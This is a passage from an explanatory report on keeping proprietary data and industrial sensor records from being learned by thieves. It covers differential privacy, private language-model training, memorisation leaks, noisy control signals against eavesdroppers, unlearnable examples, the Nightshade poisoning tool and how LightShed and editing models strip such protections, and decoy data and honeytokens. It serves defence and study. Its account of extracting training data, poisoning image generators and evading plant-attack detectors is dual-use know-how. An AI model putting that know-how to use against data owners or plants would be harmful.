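| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Pooled data, all of it, with twice the computing | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points lower on average than the model trained on everything. It kept about three-quarters of the improvement that the extra data brought over the public model. The gap was less than 3 points in mathematics but almost 10 in code, where even the earlier method did better than FlexOlmo. An organisation considering this approach would therefore need to test it on its own tasks.

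FlexOlmo also takes more compute to run. The full version has eight experts and uses 20 billion parameters for each token, compared with 7 billion in the public model.

An owner can withdraw by having the developer remove its expert, which requires no retraining. When the researchers removed the expert for news, the model got worse at writing news but barely changed on other tasks. A company could use the same feature to give each department only the experts trained on data its staff may see. Removal does not affect copies of the expert that someone has already taken.

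The expert itself can leak training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and ten attempts to continue each one. A model that had never trained on these documents reproduced 0.1% of them almost exactly, apparently because some beginnings have only one possible continuation. A model trained on public data and then only on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert reproduced 0.7%.

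The researchers consider these rates a likely upper limit for their datasets, because the mathematics collection was the smallest and the expert was trained on it three times. But someone who has the model can make far more than ten attempts per document, and could switch off the other experts to query a single expert more directly. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

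That would protect individual documents but not the patterns that make an expert useful to the other participants. A factory that contributed an expert trained on its sensor records would not share the records themselves, but it would give the other participants a working model of the factory.

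## Altering data before others see it

Segregation leaves every record intact, so a thief who gets past it can use everything in the store. An owner who has to share data, or release a model trained on it, can alter the data first. *Machine Learning Meets Data Modification* (Garofalo, Slokom and colleagues, 2022) lists some practical advantages over encryption. People can work with altered data without decrypting it, and the owner has no keys to manage. Alteration also limits what a later breach or a dishonest employee can reveal.

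### Removing detail

The simplest alteration is to leave something out. European data-protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data that a task needs, a principle called data minimisation. Garofalo and colleagues extend this principle to the information in the remaining data. They suggest altering the data so that it still serves its intended task but reveals little else. For example, a consultant who studies a waterworks' electricity bill needs each day's consumption but not the state of every pump at every second.

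Dropping a field often hides less than the owner expects, because other fields carry the same information. A plant may delete pump speed from its logs but leave the motor current, which rises and falls with the speed. *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) describes the same problem in medical text. If a hospital removes every record that mentions diabetes, an attacker may still be able to estimate how common the disease was from other attributes, such as patients' ages.

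An owner can also lower the resolution of the data. Rounding pressures to the nearest bar introduces errors of up to half a bar, but fitting a model to thousands of readings averages out most of these errors, provided the pressure varies enough to cross the rounding boundaries.

Releasing readings less often can give more protection. In the previous section, a thief who had only the readings of the simple plant could learn that 0.3 of a deviation remained after one step. This falls to 0.09 after two steps and 0.027 after three. The thief needs about 40 consecutive readings to tell 0.3 from zero with reasonable confidence. If only every second reading is released, the thief needs about 490 of them to tell 0.09 from zero, and if only every third is released, about 5,500 to tell 0.027 from zero. An engineer retuning the controller loses the same information, but one tracking a pump's wear over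 several months is hardly affected.

Aggregation replaces records with totals or averages, but comparing two totals can reveal information about an individual. If a hospital reports 120 patients with diabetes on Monday and 121 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that only one person was admitted in between learns that this person has diabetes. Companies face a similar risk. If a region has only two cement works and the government publishes their combined output, each can subtract its own figure to get its competitor's. NIST (2022) therefore lists establishments, as well as individuals and protected groups, among those that data releases should protect.

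### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the randomised procedure that produces the release. M satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ = 0, including one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely as leaving it out, and the same holds in reverse. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. A nonzero δ, usually tiny, allows for rare outputs that break this limit. The Survey Statistician (2026) gives the stricter definition without δ and explains that the procedure generally has to be random so that its output can't depend too heavily on any one person.

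A count is the easiest case, since one person can change it by at most 1. The hospital draws noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, and adds it to the count. The chance that the noise changes the count by more than t, up or down, is e^(−εt). The table shows the effect on a true count of 120.

| ε | Typical error (standard deviation) | Range that contains 95% of released counts | Limit on the ratio, e^ε |
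|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 117 to 123 | 2.72 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 90 to 150 | 1.11 |

Suppose ε = 1 and the hospital releases a count near 119. That result is e^(−1) times as likely as the most likely result if the true count is 120, and e^(−2) times as likely if it is 121. The first probability is 2.72 times the second, which is the limit for ε = 1, so nobody can be sure from this result whether the new patient has diabetes.

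The noise does not grow with the dataset. At ε = 0.1, an error of 30 amounts to 3 percentage points in a hospital with 1,000 patients, but only 0.003 points in a national register of a million people.

Each release uses up part of a privacy budget. Ten counts at ε = 0.1 use a total ε of at most 1. Someone who asked for the same count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and reduce the typical error from 14 to 1.4. Those 100 answers would use a total ε of 10, which permits a ratio of about 22,000. The hospital has to stop answering long before that, or repeat the same noisy answer.

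When δ = 0, the limit also caps the likelihood ratio in a membership inference attack at e^ε, whatever method the attacker uses and however long they analyse the output. If the attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a scan was in the training data, the output can raise that estimate to at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1, 2.7% at ε = 1 and 6.9% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 the ceiling is 97%, so the guarantee alone offers little protection, though a real attack may fall far short of that ceiling.

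A buyer therefore needs to know the value of ε and what counts as one record. NIST warns that software vendors may promise that their products make it impossible to re-identify anyone, and that these promises are hard to compare because standards are lacking. In March 2025, NIST published guidelines for judging them.

### Training a model privately

The same idea works for machine learning. Instead of adding noise to a count, the developer adds it to the corrections that training makes to the model's parameters. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, describe the standard method, which repeats these steps:

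1. Take a random batch of examples and compute each one's gradient, a list of numbers that shows how its loss would change if each parameter changed.
2. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, C, scale it down to length C, so that no example has more influence than that.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to each number in the total, and use the result to adjust the parameters.
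4. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop before it exceeds the budget.

With speed in thousands of revolutions per minute, the earlier pump rule has a = 2 and b = 0. One record shows 3.2 bar at a speed of 1.5, where the rule predicts 3.0. The gradient is −0.6 for a and −0.4 for b, and its length is √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72. If C is 0.5, clipping scales the two numbers to −0.42 and −0.28. With σ = 0.61, the noise on each has a standard deviation of about 0.31. With this much noise, a coordinator can no longer reliably recover the speed by dividing one number by the other, as it did in the previous section.

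A batch of 10,000 such records can produce a total as large as 5,000, while the noise stays at 0.31. Private training therefore needs very large batches, which take more computation. Private training also suits common events better than rare ones. A bearing failure that the model predicts badly has a long gradient, and clipping removes much of what the model could have learned from it.

Better engineering can't remove the conflict between privacy and accuracy entirely. Ertan and van Dijk consider one pass through shuffled data in M steps, with an attacker who sees every noisy update. They prove that at least one of these must hold:

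σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8)(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

With 100,000 training steps, either the noise level σ is at least 0.21, or an attacker who sees every update can test whether a particular record was used, with false alarm and miss rates of at most 27% each. Random guessing would give 50% for both. More steps help very little, since going from a thousand to a million lowers the noise threshold only from 0.27 to 0.19. In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy substantially. However, someone who steals a finished model hasn't seen every update, and Ertan and van Dijk stress that the limit comes from assuming such a powerful attacker, not from the training method itself.

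### What privacy costs current models

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained it on 2,048 specialised chips for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 passages of 1,024 tokens in each batch. That comes to roughly 53 trillion tokens, four times the size of the dataset. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, its non-private counterpart, and GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI released in 2019.

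| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma is about as useful as an ordinary model from five years earlier. The gap is smallest on questions about social situations and largest on trivia, where the answer may appear in only a few training passages. Privacy accounts for only part of the gap, because VaultGemma was trained on the data used for the older Gemma 2 series.

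The researchers tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised passages, even when they allowed small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

The guarantee covers single passages, not whole documents or people. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a passage with seven copies, the standard rule multiplies ε by seven, to 14, which permits a ratio of over a million. A company with several records about each customer should therefore treat all of a customer's records as one, even though this requires more noise.

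Private training can also make a model state falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some about subjects from after the model's original training. They then asked it to write articles on these newer subjects and used another model to check each claim against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of correct claims.

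| Fine-tuning | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the AI articles by 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning kept less than a point of that at ε = 16, and none at ε = 8. These differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 was not statistically significant across topics. But human checkers found a wider gap than the automatic score showed. In the better articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

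Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model made up facts in place of those it hadn't learned. Noise spreads the model's probabilities over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Private models also often scored better on perplexity, a standard measure of language-model quality, while stating fewer correct facts. A hospital that tests a private model only on perplexity could therefore overlook a serious fault.

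Noise can also make a model less accurate than it would be without the database. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies differential privacy to the similarity scores that a model uses to look up database entries before it answers. Without differential privacy, the lookup raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B from about 46% to 55%. With it, accuracy fell below the original 46%, to 39% at ε = 1 and about 40% at ε = 10. Accuracy recovered to between 52% and 55% at ε = 100, but e^100 is so large that the privacy guarantee is meaningless.

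### Patterns survive the noise

Differential privacy is meant to allow good answers to questions about a population and prevent good answers to questions about one person. The Living Library's *Differential Privacy for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, which reposts an introduction by NIST, illustrates the difference with "How many people live in Vermont?" and "How many people named Joe Near live in Vermont?"

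The announcement *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) likewise explains that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one training passage, but can generally supply one that appears in many. This design is right for protecting a patient, but not a factory, whose secret usually appears in every passage and so could still be learned from the model.

The simple plant from earlier sections shows how little protection remains. Suppose its owner publishes only the two sums that least squares needs to estimate a,

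Σ(X(k+1) − U(k))·X(k) and ΣX(k)²,

and adds Laplace noise to both for a total ε of 1. One record here consists of a reading, the command at that step and the next reading. If no record can change either sum by more than 9, each sum needs noise with a scale of 18. After 10,000 records of readings whose average square is 1, the second sum is about 10,000, so the noise barely matters. For a = 1.2, it typically shifts the estimate by about 0.004. The lenient detector described earlier tolerates an error of 0.33.

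The released data provably hides each second's reading but still reveals how the plant behaves. At one reading per second, 10,000 records take less than three hours to collect. To raise the attacker's error to 0.33, the owner would need an ε of about 0.012. An outside analyst using the same release would also be off by 0.33, which may be far too much for a maintenance forecast. An attacker facing a lenient alarm can tolerate more error than an honest analyst, so in this case the noise makes the data useless to the analyst before it stops the attacker.

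*Attribute Privacy* (2020) warns that facts about a whole dataset can reveal trade secrets even when its owner uses differential privacy. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) explains that differential privacy limits how well anyone can distinguish two datasets that differ in one record, while an attacker looking for a pattern wants to learn about the source of all the records. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), evidence too noisy to reveal anything about one person can still expose a property of the group when the noise averages out over a large batch.

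The argument also applies to an attacker who wants a surrogate model. Training a malware filter privately makes it hard for an attacker to tell which files it learned from, but the filter still has to separate harmless files from malicious ones, and the attacker can copy that ability by querying it. An attacker can also train a surrogate on privately released examples. The noise may make the surrogate less accurate, but it doesn't have to be as good as a commercial product. In the federated-learning experiment by Li and colleagues, a surrogate trained on a fifth of the real data worked very well.

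Differential privacy can protect a plant if the whole plant counts as one record. Suppose a pump manufacturer wants the average value of a across its customers' plants, and a always lies between 0 and 2. With 1,000 plants, one plant can change the average by at most 0.002, so at ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 0.002. The manufacturer gets an accurate average, and no customer reveals how its own plant differs from it. With five plants, the scale is 0.4 and the average is nearly worthless. The protection also depends on the plants being different, because if every customer runs the same equipment in the same way, the average describes them all.

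### Synthetic data

Synthetic data consists of invented records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Analysts can study them in place of the real records, which may describe people or a plant's operation. But a generator can memorise real records and reproduce them, as language models do, unless its developer prevents this with differential privacy or another measure.

Wang and colleagues tested what attackers can learn from such data even when it is differentially private. They treated 3,000 tweets about political topics and sets of 600 conversations between patients and doctors as private collections. The attacker tried to learn proportions, such as the share of tweets about legalising abortion or the share of patients with a mental disorder, by using a language model to label every released text and counting the labels.

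They compared several ways of releasing the data. The naive ones were to publish everything, or a random half. For differentially private synthetic text, they used two methods with ε from 1 to 4:

- Private fine-tuning trains a language model on the real texts with clipping and noise, then has it write new ones.
- Private Evolution leaves the model unchanged. The model writes candidate texts, each real text votes for the candidate closest to it, and the program adds noise to the votes before keeping the popular candidates and varying them.

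Publishing all 3,000 tweets, or a random 1,500 of them, gave the attacker almost the exact proportions. If 30% of the full set have some property, the share in the random half will usually be within a percentage point of 30%. The attacker's error also stayed low with both private methods, and changing ε made little difference. The noise averages zero, so it mostly cancels out in counts over thousands of texts.

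QuanText, the researchers' own method, deliberately changes the proportions. The owner names the attributes that matter, such as topic and sentiment. The program prepares a fixed list of possible distributions from public data, finds those closest to the private data's distribution, and picks one of them at random. A language model then rewrites each real text to fit the chosen distribution, reusing phrases from the original.

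The strength of the protection depends on the ratio of the number of distributions on the list to the number the program chooses from. As Wang and colleagues lowered this ratio from 12 to 2, the attacker's average error rose from about 1 percentage point to about 10, while a usefulness score, on which 1 is best, fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. At a ratio of 8 or less, QuanText did better than both private methods on secrecy and usefulness.

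The usefulness score averages four measures of how closely the released texts resemble the real ones, but it doesn't measure whether an analyst would reach the right conclusion. Someone who used the tweets to study how many people discuss abortion would be as wrong as the attacker, because both want the same number. The method helps when the owner can specify a secret that honest users don't need to know.

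QuanText also has a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that the language model rewrites perfectly and that style reveals nothing about content. For a single attribute, a ratio of 2 at most doubles the attacker's chance of guessing the exact secret. The tweets require 11 distributions, because stance and sentiment need separate ones within each of the five topics, so the limit rises to 2¹¹, or 2,048 times the original chance. An attacker who starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance could reach 20%, and at a ratio of 3 the formula allows the attacker to be certain. The test results are therefore better evidence for the method than the guarantee is, but they cover only one kind of attack.

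The method also isn't guaranteed to hide individual records. It reuses phrases from real texts, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether someone could recognise a particular patient's conversation. An owner who wants to protect both kinds of secret would need another safeguard for individual records.

The safety of synthetic sensor logs also depends on their purpose. If an outside engineer will use them to forecast failures, the invented tanks must fill and drain like the real ones, so an attacker can fit a model to the logs and rehearse on it. If the engineer only needs to test that software can read the files, the owner can generate logs with arbitrary tanks and pumps, and a thief learns nothing about the plant. The data can be both useful and safe only when the engineer and the attacker need different patterns.

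Methods for hiding properties of a whole dataset are much less developed than those for hiding individual records. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) found few rigorous defences, so it proposed some. Four years later, there was still no earlier defence for released text to compare QuanText with.

### A signal to hamper the eavesdropper

A plant's owner can't add noise to the readings that its controller depends on without making the controller worse. An alternative is to change the commands. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, proposes that the controller add a "privacy-enhancing signal", Γ(k), to its normal command, Ū(k):

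U(k) = Ū(k) + Γ(k).

The privacy-enhancing signal is meant to interfere earlier than a watermark would, while the attacker is still learning how the plant behaves. A watermark is a secret pattern in the commands that should reappear in genuine readings. It works against an attacker who can't see the commands, but the attacker in this study sees every command and can therefore reproduce the pattern in the fake readings.

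The researchers simulated a plant with a = 1 and disturbances with a variance of 1. They compared the normal controller with two that added random noise, one with a variance of 9 and the other 16. In all three cases, the attacker did better after watching for longer. For the same watching time, it succeeded less often when the controller added noise, and least often with the stronger noise.

The added noise makes control of this plant much worse. The normal controller cancels the whole deviation at each step, so the next reading is the disturbance plus any noise the controller added. The variance of the readings therefore rises from 1 to 10 with noise of variance 9, and to 17 with noise of variance 16. Few waterworks would accept such swings in their tanks. The study measures control cost as the average weighted sum of the squared readings and the squared commands. With both weights set to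 1, the control cost is 2 without the noise, 29 at a noise variance of 9 and 50 at a noise variance of 16.

Khojasteh and colleagues also tried a signal that the controller calculates from the plant's state instead of drawing at random. This signal also lowered the attacker's success and raised the control cost. They left it to later research to find the best signal, which would give a lot of protection while adding little to the control cost.

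They warn that strong noise can backfire by speeding up some learning methods. Added noise disturbs the plant, and an attacker can learn more from a disturbed plant than from one running steadily. In the simulated plant, noise with a variance of 9 makes the readings about 3.2 times as large, while the disturbances that obscure the pattern stay the same size. By the usual least-squares formula, the attacker's estimate of the parameter a should become about 3.2 times as accurate.

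Khojasteh and colleagues attributed the attacker's worse performance to slower learning. In a follow-up with the same main title, Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti repeated the test with a = 1.1 and the same two noise levels. They saw the same drop but attributed it to easier detection. The attacker's fake readings have to respond to the noisy commands, so they become larger too, and the detector measures the attacker's error multiplied by the reading. With a variance of 9, the attacker has to get within about 0.10 of a, instead of 0.32.

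That explanation fits the mathematics better, but it may be incomplete. On the simple plant, the attacker's estimate becomes 3.2 times more accurate, but the accuracy requirement also becomes 3.2 times stricter, so the two effects should roughly cancel. An owner should therefore test such a signal on a model of their own plant before relying on it.

The follow-up also works out how the attacker's watching time, the detection time and the control cost depend on one another. It allows for any detection method, not just the variance test. For a plant with one unknown number, the expected time before a good detector can expose the attacker is roughly

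ln(1/p) / C, where C = (â − a)² × (average squared fake reading) / (2σ²).

Here p sets the confidence required for detection, and σ² is the variance of the disturbances. Suppose the attacker's estimate is off by 0.1, σ² is 1 and p is 0.01, which corresponds to about 95% confidence. Detection then takes about 920 steps if the fake readings have an average square of 1, and about 92 if the average square is 10. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only as p approaches zero.

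Rangi and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of learning methods, the time an attacker must spend watching before the attack grows in proportion to the time they want to remain undetected. An attacker who needs two hours to damage a plant must therefore watch about twice as long as one who needs one hour, other things being equal.

The controller, for its part, has to spend energy to detect the attacker quickly. Under certain conditions on the controller, the average squared command must be at least about

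2σ² ln(1/p) / ((â − a)² D)

to expose the attacker within D steps. With the same numbers and D = 100, this comes to about 9. Halving the detection time doubles it, and an attacker who halves their estimation error quadruples it, to about 37. The defence thus becomes most expensive against the attacker who has learned most. The controller also doesn't know when an attacker will take over, so it would have to keep sending these stronger commands all the time, and pumps and valves that never settle wear out sooner.

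## Decoy data and data that is hard to learn from

A noisy control signal makes a plant run less well every day, even if nobody ever attacks it. Owners can also plan for theft by preparing the data so that a model trained on a stolen copy works badly, or so that anyone who uses the copy sets off an alarm.

### Giving the model a shortcut

Suppose a photographer adds a stripe to every cat picture and a pattern of dots to every dog picture before publishing them, both too faint for people to notice. A model trained on these pictures can tell them apart by the stripes and dots alone, without learning anything about ears or fur. It then does little better than guessing on new pictures that lack the patterns. Researchers call pictures altered this way unlearnable examples.

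Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, had a computer find the patterns. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters w to lower the loss. They adjusted the pictures to lower it too:

min over w, min over δ₁ to δₙ, of (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢ + δᵢ, w),

where δᵢ is the change to picture xᵢ, within the usual limit of 8 per colour value. Unlike the changes in an evasion attack, these bring the loss close to zero, and because training only corrects errors, the model learns very little from the picture's real content.

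A model trained on the original CIFAR-10 images recognised about 95% of new ones. After training on altered images, it recognised 20% when every image had its own pattern and 16% when all images of a class shared one, compared with 10% for guessing.

The owner has to alter nearly all the data, however, because a model can learn enough from the clean remainder. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of the images, accuracy was still 87%, against 84% for a model trained on only the clean 20%, so the altered images added little.

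In *Unlearnable Examples For Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) extended the method to time series, which include sensor logs, by altering selected segments. They report that it works against both classifiers and generative models. It may work less well against the simple models that are enough for some attacks on plants. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that cut a deep network's accuracy on images from 94% to 17% or less, but a two-layer network scored about 56% with or without them. Their own newer method reduced the two-layer network's accuracy to 18%, but it would probably have little effect on a thief who fits a pump rule with two numbers.

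### Selling the way back

An owner may want some people to learn from the data. Xu and Shu (2024), in *Hide-and-Seek*, describe a scheme in which the owner publishes altered images and sells "cleaners" that partly or fully undo the alteration. The owner makes a series of masks of increasing strength, adds the strongest, m_max, to each image x, and publishes the result. A buyer who pays for level k receives the cleaner m_k − m_max and adds it:

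(x + m_max) + (m_k − m_max) = x + m_k.

If the strongest mask raises a colour value from 100 to 106 and the buyer's level allows a mask of 2, the cleaner subtracts 4 and leaves 102.

A thief who trains on the published images gets a model no more accurate than guessing, which is 10% with ten classes. Buyers choose an accuracy between that and what the original images give, and in tests on three image collections their models came very close to it. A complete cleaner restores the original images and their full accuracy, which was about 95% for CIFAR-10 in Huang and colleagues' tests. Xu and Shu could not produce accuracies around 70% and 80% on a collection of house numbers, because a slight change in the mask caused a large change in accuracy.

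Every image in a class gets the same mask, so anyone who obtains one original image can subtract it from the published version and recover the mask for the whole class. A dishonest buyer can also pass on everything needed to remove the masks, which is only one small pattern per class. Xu and Shu did not test the scheme against a thief who tries to remove the mask.

### Removing the shortcut

Adversarial training is the best-known way to learn from pictures protected by faint patterns. At each step, the developer alters the training pictures in whatever way most increases the model's error, then trains on the altered versions. The faint patterns no longer help the model, so it has to rely on sturdier features such as shapes. A simpler method is to clean the data first, for example by compressing the pictures as JPEG files, which discards fine detail.

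The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Mild adversarial training changes colour values by up to 4, and strong adversarial training by up to 8.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Mild adversarial training | Strong adversarial training | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.5% | 89.8% | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' method (2021) | 24.2% | 84.3% | 84.6% | 86.3% |
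| A "robust" version (2022) | 22.9% | 39.5% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method (2026) | 10.0% | 31.8% | 70.6% | 85.0% |

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced the second method to counter adversarial training, but the method fails when that training is strong. Zhu and colleagues' method resists adversarial training much better, but anyone with an image editor can weaken it by compressing the images.

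The thief still gets a less accurate model, and adversarial training is slow. A model with 85% accuracy makes almost three times as many mistakes as one with 94.5%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) concedes that models will always find ways to relearn from such data, because the visible content is still there. It counts the extra computation as a practical victory. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) calls a model largely unusable when adversarial training brings it to only 74.5%. That may be true of a commercial product, but a surrogate model can be useful at lower accuracy.

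Thieves can also change how they train the model. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, found that models learn from both the picture and the added pattern early in training and only later get stuck on the pattern. By controlling the training in stages, they got past all the leading methods of the time for making data unlearnable. According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), existing methods mostly assume that the thief trains a model from scratch instead of adapting a pretrained one.

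### Protected artworks

Artists have used similar alterations on a large scale. *Glaze* (2023) presented a free program that changes a picture slightly so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style. *Nightshade* (2023) presented a form of poisoning meant to deter developers from collecting pictures after the artist has refused.

Because the defenders' programs are public, an opponent can use them to make any number of altered pictures. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such pictures. It detected 99.98% of those altered by Nightshade, flagged no ordinary ones, and then removed the alteration. It also worked on Glaze and other programs. The University of Cambridge quotes Foerster as warning that artists who use Nightshade are "still at risk" of developers training on their work.

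A year later, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* that a specially trained model was no longer necessary. They asked ordinary image-editing models to remove noise from protected pictures. This defeated six kinds of protection, including watermarks, and in a user study it beat LightShed on pictures protected by a program called Mist. Larger and newer models did better. The editing models even removed protective changes that the researchers had designed with this attack in mind.

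### The thief moves last

An owner alters the data once, and the thief can keep the copy until a better method of learning from it appears. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examined two programs, Fawkes and LowKey, that alter people's photos so that face-recognition models trained on them fail to recognise those people later. The programs raised one standard model's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

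A company that collects altered photos can defeat the protection in two ways. It can run the public programs on other faces and train a model to ignore the changes. In tests, this brought the error rate for protected users back to that of everyone else. The company can also wait for newer face-recognition models. One published in March 2021, eight months after Fawkes was released, made Fawkes ineffective, although nobody had designed it to do so.

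Updating the protection doesn't protect photos that have already been collected. When users had altered half their photos with the first version of Fawkes and half with a stronger one, the model that the stronger version targeted was wrong only 6% of the time. A single unaltered photo online could also greatly weaken the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there is no arms race, because the defender can't respond once the photos are collected.

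Whether a protection that someone will eventually break is worth using depends on how long the data must stay protected. A face changes little in ten years, so photos of it need long-lasting protection. But a plant that replaces its pumps next spring needs to protect data about the old ones only until then, so such a method could be worth using there.

### False facts and a key

Owners can also leave the true records as they are and hide them among false ones. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entries, such as "Titanic, directed by, James Cameron" or, in a drug company's graph, a link between a compound and a disease. A language model can look up facts in the graph before it answers. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Making Theft Useless*, present a system called AURA that spoils a graph for thieves in four steps:

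1. It finds a small set of entries such that every fact in the graph involves at least one of them.
2. For each of these entries, it invents plausible falsehoods, such as a link from Titanic to Martin Scorsese, or a made-up film with the same links as Titanic.
3. It tests which falsehood changes a language model's answers most, and inserts that one.
4. It attaches an encrypted tag to every entry and link, saying whether it is genuine. The owner's system decrypts the tags of whatever it looks up and discards the false items before the language model reads them.

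In tests with four graphs and four language models, a thief without the key got wrong answers to 94% to 96% of the questions that the models had answered correctly using the clean graph. The owner's answers did not change, but each query took 1% to 14% longer. Storage was a bigger drawback. The researchers added 252,145 false facts to the 134,741 true ones in the film graph, nearly tripling its size, although they describe the number of insertions as small.

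The harm to the thief is only partial. In the film graph, 57% of the wrong answers contained the correct fact next to a false one, and another 19% were refusals to answer. A thief with a second source could identify the correct fact in many of the mixed answers. The researchers reply that anyone with enough expertise to check a whole proprietary graph could have built their own. This argument is persuasive for unpublished drug research but less so for facts that appear elsewhere.

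Automatic consistency checks did poorly. Two standard tests, one for unusual structure and one for links that make no sense, together found 5.5% of the false facts. The most successful test removed 19.8%, but 82% of the previously correct answers were still wrong afterward. That test was trained on the clean graph, which a thief would not have. But a thief could write stricter rules, such as one that treats at least one release year as false when a film has two.

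The key is a more obvious weakness because the owner's system needs it for every query. An intruder who takes over that system could steal the key along with the graph. An employee who can query the system also receives clean answers and could slowly rebuild the graph from them.

A thief can test records about a plant for decoys by checking the size of the errors left over after fitting a model. Suppose the owner of the simple plant, with a = 1.2, fills half the archive with records from a simulated plant with a = 0.5. If the readings in both halves are equally large, a thief who uses least squares estimates a as 0.85. This error of 0.35 is just large enough for the lenient detector described earlier to catch forged readings. But if the readings have an average square of 1 and the real disturbances have a variance of 0.16, the errors left over from the thief's fit have a variance of about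 0.28. A thief who knows the usual size of the disturbances would see that these errors are too large and look for two patterns instead of one. The thief would then need to observe the live plant only briefly to choose between them.

### Seeded records and decoy systems

A honeytoken is a record or credential that has no legitimate use, such as a made-up customer whose email address the owner monitors, or a key to an empty account. Anyone who writes to that customer or tries that key must have seen the data. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that honeytokens still work after the data is stolen, even if nobody noticed the break-in. If the owner gives each supplier a different honeytoken, the one that gets used also shows whose copy leaked, which is how Dragos traced its stolen prompts. Documents can carry a beacon, which *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) describes as an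 embedded network call to a server.

Honeywords are decoy passwords. As *System Password Security* (2025) explains, the login system stores several next to each user's real password, all scrambled, and a separate server records which one is real. With 19 decoys, a thief who unscrambles all 20 passwords and can't tell them apart has a 95% chance of choosing a decoy at the first login, which sets off an alarm. An old leaked password might reveal which one is real. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) still lists detection rates and false alarms as things to measure in a trial.

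Thieves can try to filter out decoys. *PHANTOM* reports that three model scanners would flag 39.1% of decoys made from a standard template, but only 13% of those that imitate the organisation's own naming habits and other details. Some real thieves don't check, like the one who tried hrbrmstr's decoy keys within seconds.

A whole system can be a decoy too. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to an imitation data historian, so any visitor is suspect, and any records they copy describe a plant that doesn't exist. But the imitation has to behave like a real process, or an intruder who knows the industry will recognise it as a fake.

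None of these alarms stops an attacker from learning from the data. An attacker can fit a model to sensor readings without logging in anywhere or writing to a made-up customer, and a beacon can't reach its owner from a computer without an internet connection. An owner can plant a distinctive false record and later query a suspicious model to see whether it repeats it, but Wang, Lv and colleagues note that this fails when the thief keeps the model private.

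An alarm does give the owner a chance to respond. After a password theft, the owner can make the stolen passwords useless by changing them. The owner of a waterworks can look for the intruder and tighten the alarms, but can't easily change how fast the tanks fill.

### When the owner's models learn from the decoys

Decoys that cause errors in a thief's model will also cause errors in the owner's unless the owner filters them out. Wang, Lv and colleagues acknowledge that AURA would mislead authorised users without the filter. An analyst who exports their film graph without the filter gets data in which 65% of the facts are false. The same could happen if a backup loses its tags or a supplier receives a copy without the key.

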